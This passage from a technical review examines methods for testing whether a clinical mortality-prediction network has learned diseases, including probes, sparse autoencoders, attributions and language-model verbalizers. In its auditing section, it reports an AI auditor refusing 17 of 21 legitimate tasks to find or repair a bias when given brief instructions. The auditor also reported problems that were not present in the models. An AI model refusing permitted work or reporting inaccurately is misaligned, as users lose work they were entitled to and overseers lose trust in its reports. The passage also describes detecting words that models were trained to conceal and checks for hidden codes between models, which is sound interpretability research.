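Mincu and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with two hidden conditions, each of which affected a different outcome. The network's sensitivity to the irrelevant condition stayed close to zero, as it should have. In real patients, conditions are harder to separate. Consider the earlier toy model that ignores the kidney signal k and uses only the severity signal s:

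p = σ(2s − 3)

For the woman in the running example, whose risk is 38%, the prediction changes at a rate of 0.47 with s and 0 with k. A perfect kidney vector would point only along k, so its sensitivity would be zero. But suppose the patients with kidney disease were also sicker than the controls, and the classifier learned a direction that is 0.6 along s and 0.8 along k. The sensitivity is then 0.6 × 0.47 = 0.28, so the model seems to respond to kidney disease even though it doesn't use the kidney signal.

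The usual control is a random-concept test. The evaluator builds several hundred vectors from randomly chosen groups of patients, calculates the sensitivity to each, and checks whether the kidney vector stands out. Mincu and colleagues used a related test to decide whether a network encoded a concept at all. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times and required the real classifier to beat the ones trained on shuffled labels.

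Neither test would reveal the problem in the toy example. Random groups are about equally sick on average, so a vector that partly reflects severity would still stand out from vectors built from those groups. Matching the patients helps more, as Mincu and colleagues did by choosing controls similar in age, sex, length of stay, timing and whether they died in hospital. The evaluator can also draw random groups that differ in severity as much as the kidney patients and their controls do, so that the kidney vector has to outperform vectors that capture severity alone.

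Researchers often summarise the result as the percentage of patients with a positive sensitivity, but this doesn't work for the last hidden state of the death predictor. There,

S(x) = p(1 − p) · (w · v)

and p(1 − p) is always positive. The sign is therefore the same for every patient, and any vector will score either 0% or 100%, including one built from random groups. The evaluator should instead compare the size of w · v, with both vectors scaled to length one. In a hidden state of 128 numbers, about 95% of completely random directions would give a value between −0.17 and 0.17, so a kidney vector with a value of 0.10 would be unremarkable. A larger value would still describe only an infinitesimal step, and the evaluator would have to change the hidden state to see what a realistic one does.

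### When the nearest disease is the wrong one

Some methods name whichever disease is most similar to the patient's data. This is how an explanation in *xMICD*, discussed earlier, can point to a do-not-resuscitate code that the patient doesn't have.

The method compares each of a patient's diagnosis codes with a reference point for every disease group. It then rescales the similarities for each code, so that the closest group gets 1 and the most distant gets 0, and keeps the highest value for each group. Suppose a patient's only code is for high blood pressure, and its similarity is 0.60 to the hypertension group, 0.57 to the kidney disease group and 0.10 to the most distant group. The value for kidney disease is then

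(0.57 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.94

although the patient has no kidney disease code. The paper warns that such a value is neither the probability of belonging to the group nor a measure of severity.

*xMICD* works from the patient's own diagnoses, but an explainer that compared hidden states with a list of disease vectors would have the same weakness. One disease would always be nearest, even if the patient had none of the listed diseases or the hidden state were random numbers.

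As a control, the evaluator checks what scores patients without the disease receive. If 30% of patients without kidney disease also score above 0.9, a score of 0.94 is weak evidence. The evaluator could set the threshold so that only 5% of patients without kidney disease exceed it, then count how many patients with the disease exceed it. The explainer also needs to be able to return no disease.

### Sparse autoencoders

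A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns in the hidden states without being told about any disease. It turns each hidden state h into a long list of feature values z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from them:

ĥ = Wz + b

Here each column of W is the direction that belongs to one feature. The standard training objective, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is to minimise the average of

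‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt hidden state, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features. A common variant keeps only a fixed number of the largest features and drops the second term.

A feature is named after it is learned, when a person or a language model looks at the examples in which it is most active and describes what they have in common. In the automated scoring that Heap and colleagues used, a language model then receives the description and tries to tell real examples of the feature from false ones. A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that the patients have the disease in the description.

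#### Features in a clinical model

Sainsbury and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to FlatASCEND, a network with 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a patient's record. They represented each hidden state of 384 numbers using 3,072 features, of which only 16 could be active at a time.

In outpatient data, 45.7% of the features at the input layer responded to only one type of event, such as a particular test result. By layer 6, only 0.5% did, and the average feature responded to about 30 types. One layer-6 feature from the intensive-care data was most active for high troponin, a marker of heart damage, and also responded to raised white blood cell counts. This feature was the strongest single predictor of death. Its activity doesn't establish that it represents "heart attack", because troponin also rises in sepsis and kidney disease. Another feature responded to three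 classes of sedative, a combination typical of patients on ventilators, so it reflected a treatment.

The researchers trained the autoencoder from three different random starting points, and only 21% of the layer-6 features had close matches in all three runs. They warn against treating any single feature as a robust finding. If an explanation relies on a "heart failure" feature, the evaluator should retrain the autoencoder from other random starting points and check whether the feature reappears.

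The features also lost some information. Sainsbury and colleagues compared how well simple classifiers predicted death when given the features, the original hidden states or plain counts of recorded events, using data from the first 48 hours in intensive care.

| Dataset | Sparse features | Original hidden states | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, from 208 hospitals | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
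| MIMIC-IV | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |

In MIMIC-IV, the features predicted death less well than a count of events did. A disease could therefore be recoverable from the hidden state even if no feature seems to represent it. Because FlatASCEND received diagnosis codes, a "sepsis" feature might respond mainly to the code for sepsis.

#### Random features and random networks

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features by creating artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were among the most common, which suggests that an autoencoder could easily miss a rare disease.

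The researchers then trained autoencoders on a real language model with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. On standard tests, these autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting known concepts from a few features. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found features that the model itself uses.

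Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. In many settings, features from models with random weights received interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. The scores fell to about chance when the researchers replaced the input words with random noise, so the test could detect meaningless features. The similar scores probably arose because a random network preserves some of the structure in its input. A feature can therefore respond to a word in the text even if the network has learned nothing.

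The same could happen with a clinical model. A feature in an untrained network might respond to high creatinine because creatinine is an input, and a language model might then name the feature "kidney disease". However, Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smaller models. FlatASCEND is smaller than any of those, so the problem may be less severe in that model.

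Trained and random models also differed in a way that the interpretability scores did not reflect: in later layers, trained models' features responded to a wider variety of words, while random models' features remained tied to one or a few. FlatASCEND's features broadened similarly, which suggests that training had changed them. Sainsbury and colleagues do not report a comparison with an untrained FlatASCEND, which would have tested this directly.

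An evaluator can check features with disease names by repeating the process on an untrained version of the death predictor, using the same autoencoder settings and the same language model. If 40 features of the trained network and 35 features of the untrained one receive disease names, most of the names are probably weak evidence of what the network learned.

The names also need testing on patients whose data weren't used to choose them. With thousands of features, one will often match a disease by luck. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have cirrhosis, and none of 3,072 features is related to it. If the features are independent and vary continuously between patients, the best of them will still have an AUROC of about 0.65 in those patients. In new patients, its AUROC should be about 0.5.

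### Attributions and the reader's knowledge

When an explanation comes from an attribution method such as SHAP or LIME, the reader supplies the disease name. Someone who sees "creatinine, potassium, urine output" thinks of kidney disease and may then assume the network made that diagnosis.

*Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk* (Ho, Aczon and colleagues, 2019) examines a model much like the one in the running example. It predicted death in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles from 398 variables. It did not receive diagnoses but, unlike the model in the running example, it received drugs and other treatments. Twelve hours after admission, its AUROC was 0.93, against 0.86 and 0.88 for two standard clinical scores.

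Ho and colleagues used two attribution methods: a version of SHAP, and a search for a small set of inputs whose removal would bring the predicted risk down to zero. For a three-year-old girl with seizures caused by bleeding in the skull, the pressure inside her skull ranked third among the inputs, and a measure of blood flow to the brain ranked fifth. For an infant with pneumonia, the top inputs included oxygen saturation and breathing rate. Ho and colleagues call it remarkable that the methods found inputs specific to a patient's diagnoses without having any information about those diagnoses.

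Ho and colleagues then looked for inputs that mattered more in children with a particular disease than in other children. For sepsis, 13 of the top 15 inputs fitted the disease, and for brain tumours, five of the top 11 did. Five of the inputs for sepsis were antibiotics. They acknowledge that the results may simply reflect that children with sepsis receive antibiotics more often. They suggest comparing the attributions with how often staff measured or gave each item, but leave this for future work.

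The girl's case raises a similar problem, because doctors usually measure the pressure inside a child's skull only when they already suspect a serious brain condition. The researchers also knew the diagnoses when they judged whether the inputs fit them. Heart rate and blood pressure, which they link to the infant's infection, would also fit many other diseases.

A stricter test would show clinicians the highlighted inputs without the diagnosis and ask them to name the disease. They would do the same with a second list for each patient, made up of the most abnormal measurements and the rarest treatments, chosen without the death predictor. If clinicians named the right disease equally often from both lists, the attributions would have added nothing to what the chart already showed.

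#### Explanations that give away the outcome

Attributions can also leak the outcome they are meant to explain. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) examined methods that explain one chosen outcome at a time, such as SHAP and LIME. They proved that if such a method uses the true outcome, the few inputs it highlights can predict that outcome better than all the inputs together. They also found this leakage with popular methods on clinical data.

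Suppose a patient has high creatinine, which raises the predicted risk of death, and good urine output, which lowers it by the same amount. If the explanation can show only one input, it highlights creatinine when explaining "died" and urine output when explaining "survived". If the evaluator always explains the patient's true outcome, a reader can tell from the highlighted input whether the patient died, even though the two inputs together leave the predicted risk unchanged.

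This could create false evidence that the model has learned a disease. A reader would infer kidney disease from creatinine, and so would name it only for patients who died. If kidney disease is more common among those patients, the reader's diagnoses will match the records better than chance because they carry information from the outcomes.

Explaining the model's predicted outcome avoids leaking the true one on average, but the explanation can still be one-sided. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 52% predicted risk of death, for whom a method that explains only "death" may leave out the reasons to expect survival. They recommend methods that favour inputs that together preserve the model's predicted probability for every outcome. At a minimum, the evaluator should withhold the true outcomes from the explainer and explain the same outcome for every patient.

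#### Similar predictions with different explanations

Two networks can make almost the same predictions but receive very different explanations. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three kinds of network to detect lung cancer on CT scans. The correlations between the networks' predictions were about 0.99, but those between their LIME explanations were only 0.22 to 0.25. They conclude that the networks used fundamentally different visual reasoning.

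LIME itself could cause some of the disagreement. It divides an image into segments, hides random combinations of them and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. A second run on the same network hides different combinations, so it can give a different explanation. Poudel and Veksler used the same segments for all three networks and 1,000 altered versions of each image, which should reduce this problem. But they do not report running LIME twice on the same network, so the size of the remaining error is unknown.

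A standard correction for measurement error shows why this matters:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the correlations between repeated runs on each network. If repeated runs correlate at 0.95, an observed correlation of 0.24 implies a true correlation of about 0.25, and the networks do differ. If repeated runs correlate at only 0.30, the true correlation would be 0.80, and most of the apparent disagreement would come from LIME's variation between runs.

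The near-perfect agreement between predictions is also less informative than it looks, because any three accurate classifiers will sort most scans into the same two groups. When a network's predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, hiding a few segments of the scan may barely change it, so LIME has little change to measure.

An evaluator should therefore run the explainer several times on the same network before comparing it with others. If the woman's explanation names kidney disease in one run and heart disease in the next, neither name is reliable.

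### When a risk score correlates with many diseases

The last method, a phenome-wide association study, needs only the model's output. The evaluator calculates how strongly the risk score correlates with each disease and measurement in a large database, then reports the strongest associations.

In *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the prediction of future type 2 diabetes mellitus*, Pastika, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect and predict diabetes from ECGs. They adjusted its risk score for age, age squared and sex, then tested whether the remainder correlated with 1,452 characteristics of people in UK Biobank, a large health study. The score was associated with several characteristics, including HbA1c, blood fats and blood pressure. In people without diabetes, it also predicted later heart attacks, heart failure and chronic kidney disease.

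An explainer with access to these results could attach any of several disease names to a high score. The network was trained on diabetes labels, so the link with HbA1c does not involve a withheld diagnosis. The other links could have many causes. Pastika and colleagues did not adjust the 1,452 comparisons for body mass index and say they cannot tell whether the associations are independent of obesity.

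Some of the associations may also be tiny. Dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 1,452 gives about 0.00003. For a characteristic recorded in all 65,610 participants, a correlation of just 0.016 would meet that threshold while accounting for less than 0.03% of the variation in the score.

Even a strong correlation does not show how the disease and the score are related. In the toy model that uses only severity, the predicted risk will correlate with kidney disease whenever patients with kidney disease are sicker, even though the formula ignores the kidney signal. A network can also use a disease that does not correlate with its score. For example, it might use signs of long-standing kidney disease to lower the predicted risk for patients with high creatinine and raise it for others, and these effects could cancel out across the whole hospital.

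Repeating the analysis with a standard severity score is a useful control. If that score has the same associations as the death predictor, the associations are not evidence that the network has learned separate diseases. Adjusting for severity and body mass index would show which associations remain.

Any that remain are hypotheses about the model and still need testing. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, tested such a hypothesis about a network that predicts risk from microscope images of bowel cancer. Earlier analyses had suggested that the network gave higher scores to tumour cells invading fat, and lower scores to well-organised tissue and areas containing immune cells. The researchers moved a small window across the images to bring each feature into view. The predicted risk rose with invaded fat, as expected. But in their examples it also rose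 when normal glands or immune cells came into view, which contradicted two of the three parts of the hypothesis they tested.

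## Checking explanations written by a language model

Suppose a hospital gives a language model the woman's measurements and her predicted 38% risk of death. Her creatinine has stayed at 2.9 mg/dL for two days, she is mildly anaemic, and her NT-proBNP and glucose are high. The language model writes that her risk reflects chronic kidney disease, heart failure and diabetes. A medical student could have made the same list from her measurements alone, without knowing that a model had predicted her risk.

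Hiding the measurements from the language model that writes the explanation does not fully solve this problem. The death predictor's hidden state may preserve the measurements well enough for the language model to work out that creatinine was high and then make the diagnosis itself. The evaluator therefore needs to know exactly what the language model could read.

| What the writer reads | Where a disease name could come from, apart from anything the death predictor learned |
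|---|---|
| The prediction, the patient's values and the output of another explanation method | The values, or disease names that someone attached to that output earlier |
| The hidden state and part of the patient's record as text | The text |
| The hidden state alone | Values that the writer reconstructs from the hidden state, or a habit of naming common diseases |

### Writers that see the patient's values

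Yeo and colleagues broke a mortality model's hidden states into labelled patterns and had a language model write an explanation for each patient. The language model received the prediction, the patient's clinical values and the labels of the patterns that mattered most. For comparison, they also produced explanations from the same clinical values and the individual measurements that an attribution method had ranked highest.

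A second language model judged 50 pairs of explanations. In the comparison with Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method, it rated the pattern-based explanation's reasoning about clinical concepts better in 33 cases and the Integrated Gradients explanation's better in 15. It rated the pattern-based explanation more faithful in 15 cases and the Integrated Gradients explanation more faithful in 11, with 24 ties. Four clinicians also tended to favor the pattern-based explanations on clinical concepts and were almost evenly split on faithfulness.

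Both kinds of explanation drew on the patient's values, so this comparison can't show how many of the disease names depended on the mortality model. An explanation written from the table alone would have helped to show this.

When the researchers removed the labels, the pattern-based explanations no longer clearly beat the others. But a language model had also written those labels, so a disease name could pass from one language model to another even if the mortality model had never distinguished the disease. Yeo and colleagues reply that the labels rest on evidence from many patients and that each is tied to particular variables and times. This makes a label easier to check but doesn't ensure that it names the right disease.

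### A language model connected to a health-record encoder

*ChatHealthAI* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model that writes the explanations access to another model's internal numbers. An encoder trained on 2.57 million patient records turns each event in a record into 768 numbers. A connecting network compresses these into 64 vectors, which the language model processes as if they were words. The language model also receives the patient's age and up to 30 events in plain text. The records include diagnosis codes, so the system does not test what happens when diagnoses are withheld.

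The researchers had a larger language model write explanations from the selected events and the true outcome, then trained the encoder and the connecting network to make the writer reproduce them. This training rewarded a plausible account of the outcome, whether or not it described how the encoder's information led to the prediction.

In an experiment that comes close to testing the language model on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the encoder's numbers with random ones and left the text in place. The F1 score for predicting a hospital stay of at least seven days fell from 0.491 to 0.355. The quality of the written reasoning, which three language models rated from 1 to 5, fell only from 3.665 to 3.426. Wang and colleagues attribute the small size of this second drop to the language model and the events it could still read.

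Even that small drop is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper lists the full system's ratings on each criterion, and these average 3.426, the same figure it gives for the version with random numbers. One of the tables probably contains an error. Either way, the system could lose much of its ability to predict while its explanations seemed about as good as before.

### Verbalizers that read only the hidden state

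A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's hidden state in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained verbalizers without telling them what any hidden state meant. They did this by adding a second model, the reconstructor, which tries to recover the hidden state from the description:

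1. The researchers run a language model on a text and save its hidden state h at one token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z.
3. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the hidden state.
4. The verbalizer receives the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², so a smaller error earns a higher reward. Training makes high-reward descriptions more likely and also reduces the reconstructor's errors.

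Both models start as copies of the language model under study. Before this training, they are fine-tuned on summaries that another language model wrote of the text leading up to each hidden state. A penalty then helps keep the verbalizer's output close to the readable style of those summaries.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

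Here h̄ is the average hidden state and E means an average over many states. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.50 and reconstructing from the descriptions gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1. The practice stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These systems describe language models, which can already write. Because a death predictor doesn't produce text, its verbalizer would have to be a separate language model with a trained connection to the predictor's hidden state, and that language model would have its own medical knowledge.

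### Why a good reconstruction does not vouch for each disease

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, describes an explanation as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". But the reconstruction score covers the whole hidden state, and a single disease may account for very little of that state.

Suppose severity of illness explains 75% of the variation between patients' hidden states, and chronic kidney disease explains a separate 1%. A description that conveys severity perfectly, and nothing else, has an FVE of 0.75. If the verbalizer also named kidney disease at random, a good reconstructor would learn to ignore the name and the FVE would stay at 0.75. Naming the disease correctly every time would raise the FVE only to 0.76. So even with an FVE of 0.75, every mention of kidney disease could be a guess.

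Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly flat as training improved the reconstructions. Claims about general themes were true more often than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation gave the correct theme but named a source that the passage did not mention. By analogy, the claim "a patient with failing organs" might be more trustworthy than "chronic kidney disease".

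The researchers also found that true claims were more likely to recur in explanations of neighbouring tokens. A hospital could check whether a disease recurs from hour to hour in explanations of the model's hidden state for a patient. However, a verbalizer that names diabetes for nearly everyone would also pass.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the more basic objection that a sentence can help the reconstructor find the right hidden state while being wrong about what that state does. In their example, the first part of an explanation correctly describes a state as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part claims that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the state, so the second could be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording does not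 move the reconstruction further from the original state.

The medical equivalent would be "high creatinine, which the model treats as chronic kidney disease". The reconstructor might need only the words "high creatinine".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations could mislead by carrying a private code between the two models. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. This suggests that the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words, but it does not show that a diagnosis is correct, since a wrong diagnosis would also keep its meaning in translation.

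### Details that verbalizers make up

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested verbalizers on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. Each summary gave a name, age, sex, main complaint and, in 187 cases, a key finding. The verbalizers had to recover these facts from a language model's hidden state at the last token.

Three of the verbalizers came from earlier work that trained language models to answer questions about hidden states. Zhao and colleagues' own method reconstructs the text from the hidden state, and a separate language model then answers questions from that reconstruction. They tested it before and after extra training that rewarded better reconstructions.

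| | Three earlier verbalizers | New method, before extra training | New method, after extra training | No information about the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a name | 87–99% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| Key finding correct | 1–4% | 11% | 12% | 0% |
| Main complaint correct | 46–52% | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Sex correct | 99–100% | 96% | 70% | 70% |
| Age correct within two years | 32–39% | 49% | 27% | 20% |

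The earlier verbalizers recovered the main complaint about half the time but almost never recovered the key finding. They usually invented a name instead of leaving it out. A single sentence of an explanation can therefore mix real information from the hidden state with made-up details.

The last column shows why a baseline is necessary. The answering model scored 70% for sex with no information about the patient, so a score of 70% is no better than the baseline. Low scores are harder to interpret, because the hidden state may lack the fact or the verbalizer may be unable to read it.

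Zhao and colleagues suggest that some errors come from the verbalizer's prior knowledge of language and the world. They cite Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, who ask in *Do activation verbalization methods convey privileged information?* (2026) whether a verbalizer's descriptions contain anything a reader couldn't get elsewhere.

How much a hidden state appears to add to the original text may depend on which language model reads them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, it was more accurate from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the original text. The descriptions brought out information that the model could not otherwise report.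 But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. A hospital that uses a weak language model as its baseline could therefore overestimate how much the hidden state contributes.

The same study found that better reconstruction does not always make descriptions more useful. All the test scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became less informative about historical period and the methods the model used to solve mathematics problems, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace useful details with others that help the reconstructor more.

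They also partly remedied false claims by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying these rewards throughout training made them vague. In a clinical system, rewarding diagnoses that match the record could also teach the verbalizer to diagnose patients itself, from whatever measurements it can read in the hidden state. It would then resemble a probe and need the same controls.

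### Words that a model had learned to conceal

The best answer to these doubts comes from tests on language models trained to hide something. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used 12 models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without writing it. They applied verbalizers made for the original models, with no further training.

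The explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of tokens. To check whether the verbalizers were getting the word from the surrounding text, the researchers looked at passages that were identical for models with different secrets and contained none of the three words. In these passages, explanations contained the model's own word at 12% to 25% of tokens, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was the same, the difference must have come from the hidden states.

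Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) isolated the effect of training more directly by subtracting the original model's hidden state from the retrained model's and giving the verbalizer only the difference. The verbalizer recovered the secret word for most of the models. It could do so even at tokens before the user's question, where the word could not have come from anything the user wrote.

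These results show that verbalizers can report information that is absent from the text. However, a single word instilled by training may be unusually easy to detect, whereas a diagnosis differs between patients and its signs are usually present in the input. The experiments are most useful to a hospital as a design for its own test, in which it gives two networks the same input and checks whether the explanation changes with the network.

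### Four controls

As controls, the evaluator can withhold the clinical model's hidden state from the language model, replace it with another patient's, replace it with one from an untrained network, or delete the disease name from the finished explanation. The first three are easiest to follow when the language model receives both a short table of values and the hidden state.

In a hypothetical test, 100 pairs of patients are matched on age, sex, ward and creatinine, but only one patient in each pair has chronic kidney disease. The invented figures below give the percentage of patients in each group, with and without the disease, whose explanations name it.

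| What the writer reads | The writer makes the diagnosis from the table | The state passes on information from the inputs | Training on deaths made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own table and hidden state | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 |
| The patient's own table, no hidden state | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| The patient's own table, the partner's hidden state | 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 | 30 / 70 |
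| The patient's own table, a hidden state from an untrained network | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 |

If developers trained the writer to use the hidden state, they should train a new version for the second row and another for the fourth. Otherwise the writer might do badly just because its input is unfamiliar. They should use the original writer for the third row, which tests which of two conflicting sources it follows.

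Removing the hidden state is a fair test of the death predictor only if the evaluator also withholds most of the measurements from the writer. A skilled writer with every measurement could make the same diagnoses from the measurements alone, so the explanation would not show whether the predictor had learned them.

The controls work differently for a verbalizer that reads only the hidden state. Swapping two patients' hidden states would just swap their explanations, which repeats the matched permutation. Running the same patient through two death predictors, as Torrielli and colleagues did with their texts, is more informative. Giving the verbalizer the average hidden state shows which diseases it tends to name regardless of the patient. Giving a strong language model only the raw values can show how much medical knowledge alone can explain.

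Comparison with an untrained network is especially important for verbalizers. A verbalizer trained on the untrained network's hidden states could learn to recover creatinine and haemoglobin from them and then infer kidney disease itself. If it names the disease as accurately for the untrained network as for the trained one, its explanations are not evidence that the predictor learned anything about the disease from training on deaths.

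The last control, deletion, requires a reconstructor. The evaluator removes "chronic kidney disease" from an explanation, reconstructs the hidden state again and checks whether the error grows. Suppose deletion raises the average error from 0.300 to 0.312 for patients with the disease, but only from 0.300 to 0.301 for those without it. The name would then help reconstruct the hidden state mainly when the diagnosis is correct.

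Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with individual claims about a text. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results were noisy, and they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this pattern if the reconstructor rewarded closeness to the right hidden state rather than truth. Also, all the claims tested were about the text, not about what the model was doing with it.

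Deleting "chronic kidney disease" from the explanation can mislead in both directions. If the explanation also mentions high creatinine and anaemia, the reconstructor may recover kidney disease from those words, so the error changes little even when the hidden state contains the disease. If the error grows, the name may only have been standing in for "high creatinine". To check this, the evaluator can replace the name with "acute kidney injury" and, separately, with "high creatinine". If all three phrases give the same error, the reconstruction gives no reason to prefer the diagnosis.

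None of the four controls can confirm a statement such as "the risk is high *because of* kidney disease". Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions revealed that a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer, and performance did not improve after the early rounds of training. They also cite a study in which several methods of reading hidden states, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Testing a causal claim about kidney disease requires changing the hidden state.

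### Auditors tested on known content

When nobody knows what a network contains, it is hard to tell a correct explanation from one that is merely plausible. Two studies avoided this problem by planting something in clinical prediction models and asking a language model to find it.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict death within a month. The inputs included real clinical variables and ten laboratory values with no medical meaning. In some networks, the risk of death rose once one of these values passed a threshold, and in others only when two were both high. Since the values were meaningless, medical knowledge could not help anyone guess these relationships.

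The main auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. In some runs it had the network's weights but no tools. In others it had a calculator and access to either the weights or only the network's predictions.

With the calculator, the language model found the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that contained one and reported no false positives in 21 runs on networks without one. It did equally well when it had access only to predictions. Without the calculator, it succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights but in only four of six runs on networks with 3,457.

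Another network learned from records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65. With the calculator, the auditor identified this group in all six runs, but it also raised a false alarm in one of six runs on an unbiased network. Without the calculator, and with only a one-sentence general instruction, it refused 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to find or repair such a distortion. It refused none when the instructions were more explicit.

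The auditor also described small irregularities that the networks had picked up in training. It listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run even for networks with no planted relationship. These were real features of the networks but did not reflect anything in the process that generated the simulated patients.

In the second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from real patients in the International Stroke Trial and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the others had an implausible jump in risk. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could get predictions for any patient it made up, but it couldn't see the weights or the real patients' outcomes.

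The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same clinical model, in which the researchers had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are). This was the smallest of the planted reversals. A program written to look for these kinds of flaws found all 24.

The auditor also reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 60% of them failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but smaller than the test's threshold, or true only for some patients. The researchers could not find the other 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, in the models at all.

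With the flawed models, the planted flaw came first in the report in 68 of the 69 successful runs, so a reader who trusted only the first item would have done well. With the unflawed models, 21 of 24 runs still reported at least one problem. The first problem listed passed the test in only six of those 21 runs, and in 11 the researchers could not find it in the model.

These results are limited evidence about withheld diagnoses. The instructions in the stroke study named the three kinds of problem to look for, and the planted flaws were large. Neither study asked the auditor to name diseases. An auditor that sees only predictions also cannot determine what a hidden state contains, because two networks can make the same predictions from different internal signals. The stroke study suggests that language models are better at proposing explanations than at proposing only correct ones, so a program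 should check each proposal against the clinical model.

### Planting a disease signal

An evaluator can test an explainer in a similar way before trusting it with real diagnoses. The planted disease should be invented, so that the explainer cannot know it from medical textbooks.

1. Add four meaningless laboratory values, L1 to L4, to every patient's data.
2. Assign an invented disease, "condition Q", to a random 20% of patients. Raise L1 and lower L2 in those patients, with enough overlap that neither value gives the disease away.
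3. Simulate two sets of outcomes. In one, condition Q raises the risk of death from 10% to 25%. In the other, it has no effect.
4. Train several networks on each set. The networks receive the laboratory values but are never told who has condition Q.
5. Fit probes to confirm that condition Q is easier to recover from the networks in which it affects death. If it isn't, the planting has failed.
6. Run the explainer on new patients without revealing which network is which. A program counts how often the explanation mentions high L1 together with low L2.

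Liu and Yang included a check like step 5 in their simulations. They used a network only if it had learned at least half the strength of the planted relationship, and they rejected supposedly clean networks that showed a similar signal by accident.

Suppose that, for networks trained on deaths that condition Q affects, the explanations mention the combination for 60% of patients with Q and 10% of the others. If the figures are the same for networks trained on deaths that Q does not affect, the explainer is describing the patients' data. If they fall to 12% and 10%, the explanations depend on something the networks learned from the deaths, because both sets of networks receive the same patients.

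The evaluator should also run the opposite test, with a real disease that the network cannot detect. For kidney disease, the evaluator would shuffle creatinine, urea, potassium, haemoglobin and other related values between patients before they reach the network, in training and in use. A probe of the network should then predict kidney disease no better than age and sex do. The writer still receives everything it would normally read, including any table of true values. If it still names kidney disease mainly for the patients who have it, it must be getting the diagnosis from the table.

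Planting a single disease with a large effect would make the test too easy. The evaluator should repeat the test with weaker effects and rarer conditions until the explainer starts to fail. An explainer might reliably find condition Q when it raises the death rate by 15 percentage points but miss it when the increase is three points. In that case, if an explanation omitted a real disease with a similarly small effect, the omission would not be evidence that the network had failed to learn it.

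## Changing the hidden state to see whether the prediction depends on it

To test whether a network uses a real disease when it predicts death, an evaluator has to change the disease's signal in the network's hidden state, alter the rest of that state as little as possible, and check whether the predicted risk changes. A planted disease can't test this, though it can show whether an explainer reports what the network has learned.

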